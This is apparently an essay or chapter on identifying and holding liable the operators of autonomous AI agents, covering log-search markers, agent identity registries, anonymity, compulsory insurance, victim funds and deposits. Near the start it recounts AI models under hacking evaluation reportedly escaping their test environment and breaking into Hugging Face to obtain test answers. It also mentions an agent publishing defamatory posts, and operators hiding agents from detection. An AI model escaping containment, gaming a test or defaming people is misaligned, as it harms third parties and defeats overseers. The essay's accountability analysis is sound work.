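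Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, caught and stopped a break-in by AI models without knowing whose they were. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July 2026, reported that an autonomous AI agent had carried out the attack and that the company did not know which model powered it. By then, Hugging Face had logged more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions and reported the incident to law enforcement. The models belonged to OpenAI, which was testing how well they could hack. According to OpenAI (2026), they escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to get the answers to the test.

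The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had exposed its own data. OpenAI's later technical report explains how the two companies worked out what had happened. On 19 July, OpenAI's security software raised an alert about strange activity on OpenAI's own network, which at first seemed unrelated. On 20 July, staff investigating the alert found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had collected. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the attack, and reported that the name of an OpenAI server had turned up in its own investigation. On 21 July, OpenAI publicly accepted that its models were responsible.

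Nobody connected the two investigations until ten days after the intrusion began, even though conditions were close to ideal. OpenAI was both the operator and the model company, so it had all the records on that side. It also had a security team, and it chose to call the victim. A hobbyist whose agent misbehaves will have no security team and may prefer to keep quiet.

### Searching a model company's logs

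Chocron and colleagues propose a way to connect the two sets of evidence deliberately. An authorised body, such as a police force or a platform's abuse team, puts distinctive text where the agent will read it. The agent then sends that text to the model company as part of the model's input. The authorised body notes the time and asks each model company to search for the text in its logs from a few minutes before and after. A company that finds a match can look up the account, warn or suspend the customer, and keep the evidence for a court. Each company searches its own logs, so nobody outside it sees other customers' conversations.

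The simplest marker is an invented reference number, but any long enough passage will work if no other customer's agent was reading the same words at the time. MJ Rathbun read and answered comments on its work, so a made-up code in a comment would probably have reached the model company within minutes. The message Shambaugh wrote when closing the agent's submission could in principle have served as a marker too, if the logs still existed.

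An operator who wants to stay hidden may interfere with such codes. For these cases, Chocron and colleagues use combinations of ordinary traits, such as a caller's tone and the subject they raise. Each trait is common, but few conversations at any given moment will have all the traits the investigator secretly picked.

They tested both kinds of marker on 200,000 conversations written by an AI model, on real web pages, and on an agent solving hacking exercises that the team had built. When operators did nothing to avoid detection, a search found every reference code placed in a conversation or a server's response. Some software strips text from web pages before the model sees them, but even the harshest processing left each of the best visible codes in place more than 60% of the time.

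The table gives results for the trait method when investigators planted five traits and counted a session as a match if it showed at least four of them, or at least three if the session was a conversation. A session is one conversation, one web page or one attempt at an exercise.

| Setting | Found, no countermeasures | Found, general countermeasures | Found, targeted countermeasures | Innocent sessions wrongly matched |
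|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking exercises | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

Operators who knew which traits investigators might use could hide most conversations, though doing so had some drawbacks for them. In a related test, the hacking agent solved 39% of its exercises without the countermeasures and 17% with them.

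The false-match rate, in the last column, matters most in a lawsuit. Suppose a model company has 100,000 conversations under way when the agent reads the marked text. A rate of 1.5% would wrongly match 1,500 of them. Chocron and colleagues also report a stricter version, with nine traits planted and at least six required, which finds 79% of marked conversations and wrongly matches 0.2% of the others. That would still leave 200 innocent customers on the list. Repeating the test with different traits would help. If the errors in the two rounds were independent, fewer than one innocent customer on average would match both times, and the guilty customer would match both times in about 62% of cases. But some people's conversations may resemble the marked one every time, so the real number of innocent matches would probably be higher.

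The trait method therefore produces a list of suspects that investigators must narrow down with other evidence, and courts should not treat a match as proof of identity. The method may also work slightly less well than these results suggest. Chocron and colleagues did not test it on a real company's logs, and in two of the three settings the marked material was longer than the unmarked, which gave the detector more to analyze.

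Reference codes have almost none of these problems, and they can trace operators who are not trying to hide from a log search, which includes most careless operators. The Rathbun operator concealed their name from the public, but there is no sign that they altered what the agent read before it reached the model.

### Where tracing fails

Searching a model company's logs won't identify an operator who uses a self-hosted model, which runs on hardware they control, because they have no account with a model company. Chocron and colleagues leave such agents out of their method. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a statement of research priorities called the Singapore Consensus, put models that anyone can download only 3 to 12 months behind the leading ones, and an agent can write a nasty blog post with a much weaker model than the best. To trace these agents, the victim has to rely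 on the platform and the internet provider.

Even when a model company finds the right account, the name on it may be false, or a criminal may have used someone else's stolen details. Many customers also reach AI models through a reseller that uses a single account for all of them. The victim then also needs the reseller's records, which may require another subpoena.

The operator may have used several model companies, as the Rathbun operator did, but an investigator can send the same request to all of them and needs only one match. The method works only if the company that has the match is honest and willing to search for it. A company in a country that has little contact with the victim's courts can ignore the request.

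A private person suing for defamation is also not one of the authorised bodies that Chocron and colleagues have in mind. The plaintiff would need a subpoena, and it is uncertain how judges would treat a subpoena requiring a company to search many customers' conversations for a phrase. The closest precedent favours the victim. In the *New York Times*'s copyright suit, a federal court ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with users' identities removed. A request for one account name would cover much less data, but it would remove someone's anonymity, so a judge would probably apply *Dendrite* or *Cahill* first.

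A more practical difficulty is that model companies often delete business customers' logs after about a month, and a contested subpoena takes much longer than that. Within days of the harm, a victim would have to ask every company that might have been involved to preserve its logs. A legal duty to keep logs for a year would solve this, but it would somewhat reduce the privacy of everyone else who uses the models.

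### Giving agents an identity in advance

Several proposals would tie an agent to a person before it acts, so that nobody has to search for that person afterwards. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, use "thin identity" to mean linking every action an AI takes to a human who is answerable for it. They compare this to the rules that require banks to verify their customers' identities. They use "thick identity" to mean telling one AI agent from another so that the law can reward or punish the agents themselves. A victim who wants to sue an operator needs only thin identity. Arbel and colleagues would provide both through a new kind of company that AIs run and identifiable humans own, and they argue that voluntary adoption would not be enough.

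In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues made the more modest proposal that each running instance of an AI system carry an identifier. Anyone dealing with the instance could use the identifier to look up relevant information, such as whom to contact if the system malfunctions, and a website could turn away agents without one. Chan and colleagues thought identifiers would be most useful where an AI could have a large effect, for example when it moves money or contacts real people. This remains a proposal. The Singapore Consensus lists traceable identity among ten principles for managing agents, but treats the infrastructure for it as a research priority.

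China has gone further by building a national identity system for agents. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes the system as complete and due to open to the public in the third quarter of 2026. The paper predates the launch, so it reports no results from real use, and some of its authors work for the bodies that run the system.

Under this system, a person proves their identity once to a service run by the Ministry of Public Security. They then register each agent separately. The ministry knows who the person is, and a second body, the State Information Center, knows which agents belong to which pseudonym, but neither has the other's information. A website that deals with an agent receives only the agent's identifier and a digital signature. To identify the person behind an agent, a legal authority has to compel both bodies to disclose this information.

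He and colleagues contrast this with the commercial approach, which registers agents to a sponsor visible to the software vendor or the business. They argue that closely monitoring an agent does not help a victim who cannot name a defendant, and that reputation scores and safety restrictions do not compensate anyone. They think a person who suffers legal harm needs a reliable way to trace the agent's action to a specific person, but that not every website needs to be able to do so.

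They also acknowledge the system's weaknesses. No mathematical barrier prevents the two halves from being combined, so a government that can give orders to both bodies can identify anyone it likes. They claim only that doing so leaves a record in two places. The registered person may be a stand-in who has nothing to do with the agent. A website can also choose to accept agents that present no signature, in which case the system records nothing.

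Every scheme of this kind depends partly on whether websites refuse unregistered agents, just as number plates are useful because police stop cars that lack them. If GitHub and its competitors accepted only registered agents, a hobbyist who wanted their agent to contribute to scientific software would have to register it, but a fraudster would probably pass theirs off as a human.

Senator Mark Warner's draft AI AGENT Act dates from June 2026, and the Stop Rogue AI Act from September. Neither of these American proposals had become law by early December, and bills that Congress has not passed lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027.

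### The case for anonymity

Many people have good reasons to speak anonymously. Employees report fraud by their bosses, patients discuss their illnesses, and residents criticise local officials. In *McIntyre v. Ohio* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down a law against anonymous campaign leaflets. McNealy, in *A Textual Analysis of the Influence of McIntyre v Ohio Elections Commission*, examines whether courts have extended that protection to online comments and whether they limit it to political speech. The *Dendrite* and *Cahill* tests protect at least some anonymous posts about companies and local councillors.

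Some plaintiffs sue only to learn who someone is. The *Cahill* court warned of people who "bring suit merely to unmask the identities of anonymous critics", as quoted in Skadden's *The 21st Century Federalist Papers* (2015). In 1999 the weapons maker Raytheon sued 21 John Does over messages on a Yahoo board and learned that some of them were its own employees. It dropped the suit after several had left the company, without ever having to prove that anyone had broken the law. Levy's *Litigating Civil Subpoenas to Identify Anonymous Internet Speakers* describes how Video Professor tried to identify people who had complained about it online, attracted terrible publicity, and withdrew its subpoenas when it could not show that the complaints were false.

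A rule that made every agent carry its operator's name would expose people such as whistleblowers, who might use an agent to sort through documents and publish the result, partly because it disguises their writing style. A person who publishes through an agent has a right to anonymity, although the agent itself has none.

Gleicher (2008), in *John Doe Subpoenas*, argues that anonymity can also silence people by protecting online harassment that drives its targets out of public discussion. He would adapt the distinction between public figures and private people to decisions about unmasking. An operator whose agent attacked a senator would then be harder to unmask than one whose agent attacked a volunteer programmer. This distinction is sensible because criticism of senators is more valuable to the public and senators can answer it more easily.

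The usual reply to the case for anonymity is identity escrow, in which someone keeps the operator's name secret unless a court orders its release. The John Doe procedure already works this way when the internet provider has the right name. Under *Dendrite*, the plaintiff must produce evidence that the statements are false, so a truthful whistleblower should remain anonymous, while an operator whose agent invented a crime would be identified. Escrow would extend this protection and accountability to cases in which nobody currently has the operator's name.

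But escrow requires someone to collect the names of many people who have done nothing wrong, and South Korea's experience is discouraging. From 2007 the country required users of large websites to verify their identities before posting. The communications regulator reportedly found that malicious comments fell by only about 0.9 percentage points in the first year. In 2011 hackers stole the details of about 35 million users from one internet company, and the next year the Constitutional Court struck the law down. Splitting the records between two bodies, as China does, would make theft less damaging, but it would not reassure dissidents who fear the government, since it controls both bodies.

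The Korean result also suggests that registering an agent may not deter its operator from causing harm. People who had given their real names kept writing abusive comments, presumably because they did not expect anyone to sue them. A registered operator may not expect a lawsuit either.

An escrow scheme for AI agents could be narrower than the Korean law. It could cover only software that acts without human approval, leave the names with model companies, which mostly have them already, and require the evidence demanded in *Dendrite* before any name is released. People who write their own posts would not have to register. The remaining burden would fall on whistleblowers who use agents, and they could avoid it by approving each post themselves, the same precaution that liability is meant to encourage.

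### What a name is worth

In the earlier example, victims identified only one operator in three, and the probability of being held liable was 10%. If tracing became perfect and nothing else changed, that probability would triple to 30%. Under strict liability, an operator who could pay the full $100,000 would then save $450 a year in expected liability by reviewing the agent's posts, up from $150. Review costs $300, so this operator would start doing it. Review would break even if victims identified two operators in three.

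Better tracing would probably also lead more victims to sue, because part of the $40,000 cost of a case is spent on finding the defendant. If a quick log search cut the total to $25,000, the minimum harm worth suing over would fall from about $67,000 to about $42,000.

These gains depend on the operator having money. With a 30% chance of being held liable, an operator needs about $67,000 in reachable assets before review pays for itself. An operator with $10,000 would reduce its expected liability by only $45 a year. Even if investigators identified every operator, every victim sued and every suit succeeded, that operator would spend $300 on review to save $150 a year.

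## Compulsory liability insurance

An operator with $10,000 has little reason to spend $300 on review, because the victim would bear most of any large loss. Liability insurance can change that. The insurer promises to pay the victim up to an agreed limit and charges the operator a premium in advance, based on what it expects to pay out. An operator who could never pay $100,000 in damages might still be able to afford a yearly premium. *Insuring emerging risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) proposes making insurance compulsory for some uses of AI, much as it is for drivers.

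### Why operators with few assets do not buy cover

In the running example, an unreviewed agent does $2,000 of expected harm a year, so a break-even insurer would charge $2,000 for full cover. Without insurance, the operator with $10,000 expects to lose just $200 a year. The other $1,800 of the premium would pay for damages that no court could have collected from the operator.

Buying a little cover doesn't help either. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance as solutions to the judgment-proof problem* (Shavell, 2005) gives the example of someone with $10,000 and a 10% chance of causing $50,000 of harm. Uninsured, they expect to lose $1,000. If they pay $100 for $1,000 of cover and then cause the harm, the victim takes both the insurance money and their remaining $9,900, so their expected cost rises to $1,090. A risk-averse person might still insure, but only nearly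 full cover would protect their savings, and that much cover is expensive.

Compulsory insurance makes people with limited assets pay for more of the harm they may cause. Shavell describes a person who has $100,000 and a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. Their expected liability is $1,000, but if the law makes them buy $500,000 of cover, they pay a premium of $5,000.

Compulsory insurance first affects whether people run an agent at all. Without insurance, the operator with $10,000 gained by running an unreviewed agent worth $600 a year to them, even though it did more harm than good. If they had to pay a $2,000 premium, they would switch it off. This happens even if the insurer knows nothing about how the operator supervises the agent.

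Compulsory insurance can also shut out people who value running an agent at more than its expected harm but lack the cash for the premium. A hobbyist, unlike a business, has no future earnings from the agent to borrow against. For this reason, Shavell finds that the best amount of compulsory cover may be less than the full harm.

### Whether the insurer can verify review

Suppose the insurer can see whether an operator reviews the agent's posts, and charges $500 a year to those who do and $2,000 to those who don't. The $1,500 discount exceeds the $300 cost of review, so operators review the posts however little they own. Shavell proves more generally that when insurers can observe care, people who have to buy cover take as much care as if they owned assets equal to the required amount. Compulsory insurance then also works better than barring people with few assets from the activity.

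If the insurer cannot see what operators do, it has to charge everyone the same. An operator with full cover who spends $300 on review gets nothing for it, so nobody reviews and the premium settles at $2,000.

In this case Shavell finds that insurance makes people less careful than they would be without it. The usual reason is moral hazard, meaning that people take less care when an insurer will pay for their losses. A person with $200,000 who causes $100,000 of harm would pay only $20,000 of it if they had $80,000 of cover. The premium also weakens the motive to take care for people whom a large judgment would ruin with or without insurance, because someone with $200,000 who spends $30,000 on a premium has only $170,000 left to lose.

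How much an insurance mandate reduces care depends on its terms. Shavell examines a common rule under which a person's cover and assets together must reach the required amount. If that amount is $100,000, an operator with $30,000 would buy about $70,000 of cover and still lose nearly all their savings after a $100,000 judgment. Review would save them about $445 a year, almost the same as without insurance, so they would keep reviewing. If the law instead made everyone buy $100,000 of cover, this operator would have nothing at stake and would stop reviewing. The operator with $10,000 wouldn't review even without insurance, so insurance cannot make them less careful.

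Insurers also use deductibles, which make the customer pay the first part of any claim. In the example, the deductible would have to be at least $20,000 to make review worthwhile, and the operators who most need a reason to review don't have $20,000.

An insurer could instead offer the $500 premium to anyone who promises to review, then refuse to pay if it discovers after a claim that they didn't. An operator with $10,000 who breaks the promise has a 2% chance a year of losing everything, which costs them $200 on average. Breaking the promise saves them $300, so they will break it. Only operators with more than $15,000 have reason to keep it. A refusal to pay also leaves the victim with little or nothing.

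The insurer therefore needs to check before any harm occurs. Software could hold each post until a person approves it and send the insurer a record, much as some car insurers fit devices that report on driving. But the record would prove only that someone had clicked a button. In *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, the actuary James Li discusses agents that people run through OpenClaw, the program behind MJ Rathbun. Li thinks cover for these agents is hard to price because they leave few records of what they did and don't behave the same way each time.

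### Why insurance does not solve anonymity

The table shows the fair premiums for $100,000 of cover under strict liability, assuming that every harm leads to a successful claim. If only one harm in ten does, the insurer expects to pay a tenth as much and can lower the premium to match.

| Share of harms that lead to a successful claim | Premium without review | Premium with review | Discount for review |
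|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $2,000 | $500 | $1,500 |
| 50% | $1,000 | $250 | $750 |
| 20% | $400 | $100 | $300 |
| 10% | $200 | $50 | $150 |

At 10%, the discount no longer covers the $300 cost of review, even if the insurer can verify perfectly that the operator reviews. The insurer also has less reason to check, since review saves it only $150 a year per customer. Under a negligence rule, the insurer would expect to pay almost nothing for an operator who reviews, which raises the discount to $200, but that is still less than review costs.

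Insurance thus gives a poor operator the same incentives as a rich one, but even a rich operator doesn't review if victims rarely find it. Comments on California's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models* (Institute for Law & AI, 2025) argue that insurance "likely will not work without liability". An insurer has no reason to charge for harm that its customer will never have to pay for.

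Compulsory insurance could raise the share of harms that lead to claims, because some victims don't sue an operator who has no money, and an insurer could pay them. The 10% figure is based on the assumption that only half of the victims who identify an operator sue. If all of them sued, the share would double to 20% and review would just break even. But insurers also hire experienced lawyers to defend their customers, so fewer suits might succeed.

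### Evidence from compulsory car insurance

Massachusetts made car insurance compulsory in 1927, and 45 American states had done so by 1997. *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Dehejia, 2003) examined how these laws affected road deaths between 1970 and 1998. It used the introduction of mandates, which led some drivers to buy insurance for reasons unrelated to how dangerous the roads were. Simply comparing states with many and few uninsured drivers would be misleading, because people may buy insurance in response to dangerous roads.

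The mandates cut the share of uninsured drivers by 2.4 percentage points, from a base of 12.9%. Each one-point fall in that share raised road deaths by about 2%. People who bought insurance only because the law required it seem to have driven less carefully afterwards.

If both estimates are right, a typical mandate should have raised deaths by about 5%, but the study found no clear effect when it directly compared deaths before and after the laws. Cohen and Dehejia suggest that drivers who stayed uninsured became more careful because they were now breaking the law. They may be right, but the 2% estimate is less certain than the finding that mandates got more people insured. *On the Road Again*, a study of American states from 1982 to 2006, gives the estimate some support, finding that road deaths tended to be higher where states raised the minimum amount of cover.

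Cohen and Dehejia also examined no-fault laws, under which drivers claim from their own insurers and have less right to sue each other. These laws raised traffic deaths by about 6%. Earlier studies had disagreed about the effect, partly because they hadn't separated it from the effect of compulsory insurance. The result is evidence for the fourth premise, that ordinary people take more care when others can sue them.

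Moral hazard could be worse for AI agents than for cars. A fully insured driver still risks injury in a crash, but a fully insured operator may lose nothing when their agent defames a stranger.

### Evidence from insured fuel tanks

Car insurers in those years could see a driver's accident record but not how carefully they drove. With underground fuel tanks, insurers can observe the precautions that matter. In the late 1980s the federal government began requiring petrol stations and other tank owners to prove they could pay for leaks. Many states helped by setting up funds that covered the damage for a flat fee, typically $100 a tank, whatever the tank's condition. Michigan's fund ran out of money, and from July 1995 owners there had to buy private insurance. Neighbouring Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund.

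Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, compared leaks in the two states before and after the change.

| | Yearly leaks per 100 sites, 1990–94 | Yearly leaks per 100 sites, 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |

Leaks fell in both states because owners were replacing old tanks to meet new federal standards, but they fell by an extra 1.53 per 100 sites in Michigan. Yin and colleagues estimate that this amounts to more than 3,000 leaks avoided over eight years and about $400 million saved in clean-up costs. Sites closed at about the same rate in both states, so closures do not explain the difference.

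Insurance premiums can probably encourage precautions. One large insurer's annual premiums ranged from $185 for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled tank over 35 years old. A double-walled tank cost about $3,000 more to buy but saved its owner more than $5,300 in premiums over 30 years, in present-day terms. The insurer could verify a tank's age and construction without monitoring anyone's behavior.

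The estimate of 3,000 leaks may be a little too high, because Michigan started with more leaks and so had more room to improve. If its rate had fallen by the same percentage as Illinois's, it would have reached about 3.5, which suggests that insurance prevented closer to 2,000 leaks. The comparison is also between private insurance and a flat-fee fund, so it shows the value of pricing risk accurately rather than of having insurance at all. On whether having insurance helps, Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011), in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, argue that fines fail to deter small firms that can escape them through bankruptcy, and that insurance can deter these firms.

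Reading an agent's character file is the closest an insurer can come to inspecting a tank's wall. The insurer could read the file before setting a premium and charge more if it tells the agent not to stand down. But the operator, or the agent itself, can edit the file in seconds after the inspection, whereas a tank owner can't replace a steel wall the next day.

### The dispute over insurers as regulators

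Insurers have sometimes made whole industries safer, but researchers disagree about whether they could do the same for AI. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurance can reduce harm when people already had too little reason to be careful, for instance because they couldn't pay damages, and insurers do enough monitoring and pricing to outweigh moral hazard. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance, though he completed the research before joining and the company did not fund it.

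*Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) gives the example of nuclear power. By the 1970s, insurers had very little data on accidents but estimated that a serious incident would happen about once in 400 years of reactor operation. A government report of the time put the figure at once in 20,000 years. According to Trout, the insurers turned out to be roughly right.

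Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, expect AI insurance to repeat the failures of insurance against hacking. Hacking insurers lacked data because most victims didn't disclose attacks. They relied on questionnaires that missed technical details and set most premiums by a company's revenue or industry, so customers gained little by improving their security. After an attack, some insurers sent in lawyers to keep the investigation's findings out of court, which reduced the customer's liability without making anyone safer.

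Trout replies that insurers now scan customers' systems continuously and insist on some basic precautions. He adds that even crude premiums rise with the amount of risky activity. This matches Shavell's analysis, in which a flat $2,000 premium shuts down agents that do more harm than good but gives no one a reason to review. Both sides want governments to require more reporting of AI incidents, which would help insurers set prices.

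Most of this argument is about large AI developers and their corporate customers. For hobbyists, the lack of data is a smaller problem. At the example's rate, 100,000 insured hobbyists running unreviewed agents would cause about 2,000 harms a year, and an insurer could learn a good deal from even 200 claims. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that insurers can model frequent, visible harms such as car crashes. But checking precautions is a bigger problem, because no insurer can afford to send an expert to inspect a customer who pays $500 a year. Many hobbyists also use the same few models, so one faulty update could lead to thousands of claims in a week.

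Trout would require a few major developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a specialised insurer that they own jointly. He finds that insurers have much less scope to improve safety when risks are small. He rejects a "broad, shallow and permissive" mandate as the worse option, and a law requiring everyone who runs an agent to buy modest cover would be both broad and shallow.

Insurance is more promising for small firms that sell services through AI. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (Amir, Chriki and Omer, 2024) discusses start-ups that give legal advice to thousands of people but own too little to pay for a systematic error. It proposes that insurers monitor how often the advice is wrong and adjust premiums to match. These firms have customers and a business to protect, so they are unlikely to vanish, and an insurer can test their software by asking it questions.

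Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, objects to holding commercial AI suppliers strictly liable. Many injured people already have health insurance. If suppliers must insure against the same injuries, customers pay for cover twice, once in their own premiums and again in higher prices. Strict liability could then leave the people it protects worse off, unless its safety benefits exceed the cost of the extra insurance.

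This objection is weaker when a hobbyist's agent defames someone. Few people insure their reputations, so compulsory insurance would duplicate little existing cover, and the victim is usually a stranger who buys nothing from the operator. The objection is stronger when agents break into companies' computers, since many companies already insure against that.

### What insurers covered in 2026

A mandate is useful only if insurers sell the required cover, and in 2026 many were withdrawing cover for AI. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), by the Washington think tank CSIS, says that over 60 insurers applied that year to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. It cites a news report that state regulators had approved more than 80% of such requests. Most existing corporate policies predate the AI boom and don't mention AI, so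 they probably cover such damage until renewal.

Some exclusions are extremely broad. *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners* (Afroze, 2026) quotes one from the insurer W.R. Berkley that rules out claims over any "actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence". Read literally, this could exclude a claim because an employee had used a chatbot to draft a letter.

A few insurers, by contrast, do cover AI risks. CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its products in June 2026, and Beazley asks customers how they manage their AI before insuring them. Such policies pay at most $25–50 million per customer, which is small for a leading AI company but far more than a hobbyist would need. Zhu (2026), in *Insurance of Agentic AI*, expects cover for agents to come from several complementary policies rather than a single new one, because the harms agents cause span existing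 insurance categories.

These products are for businesses. A hobbyist would more likely turn to their household insurance. Standard American homeowners' policies cover liability for bodily injury and property damage but not defamation. Homeowners can often buy an extension that covers libel and slander, although it typically excludes business activities and statements the customer knew to be false. An operator who never read the agent's post did not know it was false, so the extension might well apply unless the insurer had added an AI exclusion.

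Insurers generally refuse to pay for harm that a customer intended. This prevents people from deliberately hurting others at an insurer's expense, but it also means a malicious operator's policy may be worthless to the victim. Legislators could require insurers to pay such victims and then recover the money from the operator. Premiums would still do little to deter malice, because an insurer cannot identify in advance which customers plan to smear someone.

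If no company wanted to insure hobbyists, a state could divide them among insurers, as states already do with drivers no insurer wants. Afroze proposes pools, modelled on the clubs shipowners formed in the 1850s, through which AI suppliers and their business customers would insure each other. Membership would be compulsory only above certain sizes, such as 10,000 hiring decisions a year, so the pools would leave out a hobbyist with one agent.

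### Who would check that an agent is insured

Insurance mandates work best when someone can turn the uninsured away. Nearly all major oil ports refuse tankers that lack liability insurance. In 2012, according to CSIS, the United States and its allies kept most of the world's tankers from carrying Iranian crude by cutting off access to that insurance. Fuel tanks are also easy to police because they don't move. Inspectors in Michigan and Illinois visited 30–40% of them each year, and officials believed that almost every owner had the required insurance.

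Insurance is harder to check for cars. Cohen and Dehejia found that verifying insurance at vehicle registration cut the share of uninsured drivers by a further 1.7 percentage points, but asking for proof of insurance after an accident made no measurable difference. In 1997, when nearly every state had a mandate, the estimated share of uninsured drivers still ranged from 4% in Maine to 30% in Colorado and South Carolina.

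Nobody has to register an AI agent in the United States, so under a mandate passed today, the authorities would discover that an operator was uninsured only after the agent had hurt someone, and only if they could find the operator. This kind of check failed for cars. Operators who expected to stay hidden would not buy insurance, even if careful people did.

A website or model company could demand a policy number before it served an agent, much as a port can demand proof of insurance from a ship. The number would also help a victim trace the operator, because the insurer would know its customer's name, and the victim could claim from the insurer directly. This requirement would not affect someone who used a self-hosted model and published on their own website.

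### Funds for victims of uninsured and untraced drivers

Several countries accept that some drivers will always evade the rules, and compensate those drivers' victims from a common fund. The UK's Motor Insurers' Bureau, which insurers set up in 1946, compensates people injured by uninsured drivers and by untraced hit-and-run drivers. Motor insurers pay for it through a levy and pass the cost on to their customers. The fund also covers some deliberate harm. In *Gardner v Moore* (1984), the House of Lords held that the Bureau had to compensate a man whom an uninsured driver had run down on purpose.

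The Bureau can try to recover its money from an uninsured driver it can identify. If the driver is never traced, the Bureau compensates the victim and the driver pays nothing. The fund therefore does nothing to deter hit-and-run drivers, and its money comes from people who obeyed the law.

The British levy is bearable because most drivers are insured, but a fund for victims of AI agents could be much more expensive for operators who obey the law. Suppose that 1,000 operators buy insurance and review their agents' posts, while another 1,000 do neither and stay hidden. The hidden operators' agents would cause about 20 harms a year, costing $2 million in total. To pay for that, each insured operator would owe a $2,000 levy on top of a $500 premium, which would push many of them into hiding too.

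Fraud would also be easier. The Bureau limits claims for property damage by untraced drivers, partly because people can invent a hit-and-run. Someone who wanted $100,000 from a fund for victims of AI agents could have their own agent defame them from an anonymous account.

A fund might still improve deterrence by helping to find operators. The Motor Insurers' Bureau runs a database of insured vehicles that the police use to spot uninsured ones. A fund for agents' victims could employ its own investigators and spread their cost over thousands of cases, which no single victim can do. But it could recover at most $10,000 from an operator who had only $10,000, so a fund trying to save money would search mainly for wealthier operators.

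## Bonds, deposits and agents that hold their own assets

Insurers and compensation funds cannot recover money from an operator they never trace. A deposit avoids this problem because the operator pays before anything goes wrong. If the agent harms someone, a court or arbitrator can take the money without finding out who paid it.

### Deposits, surety bonds and minimum assets

Under a minimum-asset rule, people may run an agent only if they own assets worth at least a set amount. They keep control of those assets, so they can later spend them or put them out of creditors' reach, and a victim still has to find and sue them. With a cash deposit, a third party, such as the platform the agent uses, holds the money. It pays the money out if the agent does harm, or returns it some time after the operator stops running the agent.

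A surety bond is a promise by a guarantor, called a surety, to pay up to a fixed sum if the agent does harm. The operator pays a yearly fee. Unlike an insurer, a surety that pays out then tries to recover the money from the operator. In American bail, for example, a bond company guarantees that a defendant will turn up in court and looks for those who don't. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok's *The Fugitive* (2004) found that defendants released on such bonds were 28% less likely to miss court than similar defendants released on their own promise to appear. Those who did miss court were 53% less likely to stay at large for long.

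A bail bond company knows its customers' names and often has a relative's signature. A surety could not pursue an anonymous operator, so it would demand collateral worth the full amount of the bond. The operator would in effect pay a deposit plus a fee.

| | Who holds the money before any harm | Who finally bears the loss | Does it require the operator's name? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum-asset rule | The operator | The operator, if the victim can collect | Yes |
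| Cash deposit | A third party | The operator | No |
| Surety bond | The surety | The operator, if the surety can collect | Yes, unless the surety holds full collateral |
| Insurance | The insurer | The insurer | Yes |

Courts already take property from owners they cannot identify. *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents* (Pearson 2026) gives the example of maritime law, under which a court can seize and sell a ship to pay a claim even if nobody knows who owns it. A closer parallel is the American law that, since 1999, has let a trademark owner sue a web address itself when they cannot find the person who registered it. The court can cancel or transfer the address but cannot award damages because, without a deposit, it has no money to award.

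Operators who post deposits would seldom be fully anonymous, because rules against money laundering would often require the company holding the deposits to check their identities. But the company could keep the names private, and a victim could claim the deposit without a subpoena for the operator's name.

### What a deposit would do in the running example

Suppose an operator forfeits the whole deposit whenever their agent defames someone. Review cuts the yearly chance of that from 2% to 0.5%, so it saves the operator an average of 1.5% of the deposit a year. If the deposit is $20,000, the saving is $300, which just covers the cost of review. This holds even if nobody can ever identify the operator. Nobody has to check whether the operator reviews the posts either, which was the main difficulty with insurance.

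But a deposit ties up money. At 5% interest, a $20,000 deposit costs its owner $1,000 a year. A careful operator also spends $300 on review and loses an average of $100 in forfeited deposits, for a total of $1,400. An operator who values the agent at $1,000 a year will therefore not run it, even though careful use would cost society only $800.

The holder could reduce this cost by investing the deposit and passing on the earnings. If the deposit earned 4% and the operator could have earned 5% elsewhere, tying up the money would cost only $200 a year, and the total would fall to $600. The person who values the agent at $1,000 would then run it and review its posts. Because a $20,000 deposit covers only a fifth of the damage, someone who values the agent at $700 would do the same, even though it does more than $700 of harm.

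The holder must also keep the deposit for some time after the agent stops, or the operator could withdraw it as soon as a false post appeared. If victims have a year to sue, an operator who runs an agent for one month might have to leave the deposit in place for thirteen months.

If some harms never lead to forfeiture, the deposit has to be larger. The table assumes that the deposit earns its owner nothing.

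| Share of harms that lead to forfeiture | Smallest deposit that makes review worthwhile | Yearly cost at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $20,000 | $1,000 |
| 60% | $33,333 | $1,667 |
| 20% | $100,000 | $5,000 |
| 10% | $200,000 | $10,000 |

Few hobbyists could pay any of these sums. The operator with $10,000 could not pay even the smallest without borrowing, and a lender would want to know who they were. Deposits this large would make some operators more careful, but their main effect would be to stop most hobbyists from running agents that publish about other people.

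The sums are so large because human review is expensive compared with the small risk it removes. If a second AI model could check each post for $30 a year and catch as many false claims, a $2,000 deposit would be enough, at a cost of $100 a year. A careful reviewer mostly checks whether claims have sources, which AI models can also do. But if the second model tends to make the same factual errors as the first, it will miss some of the worst posts.

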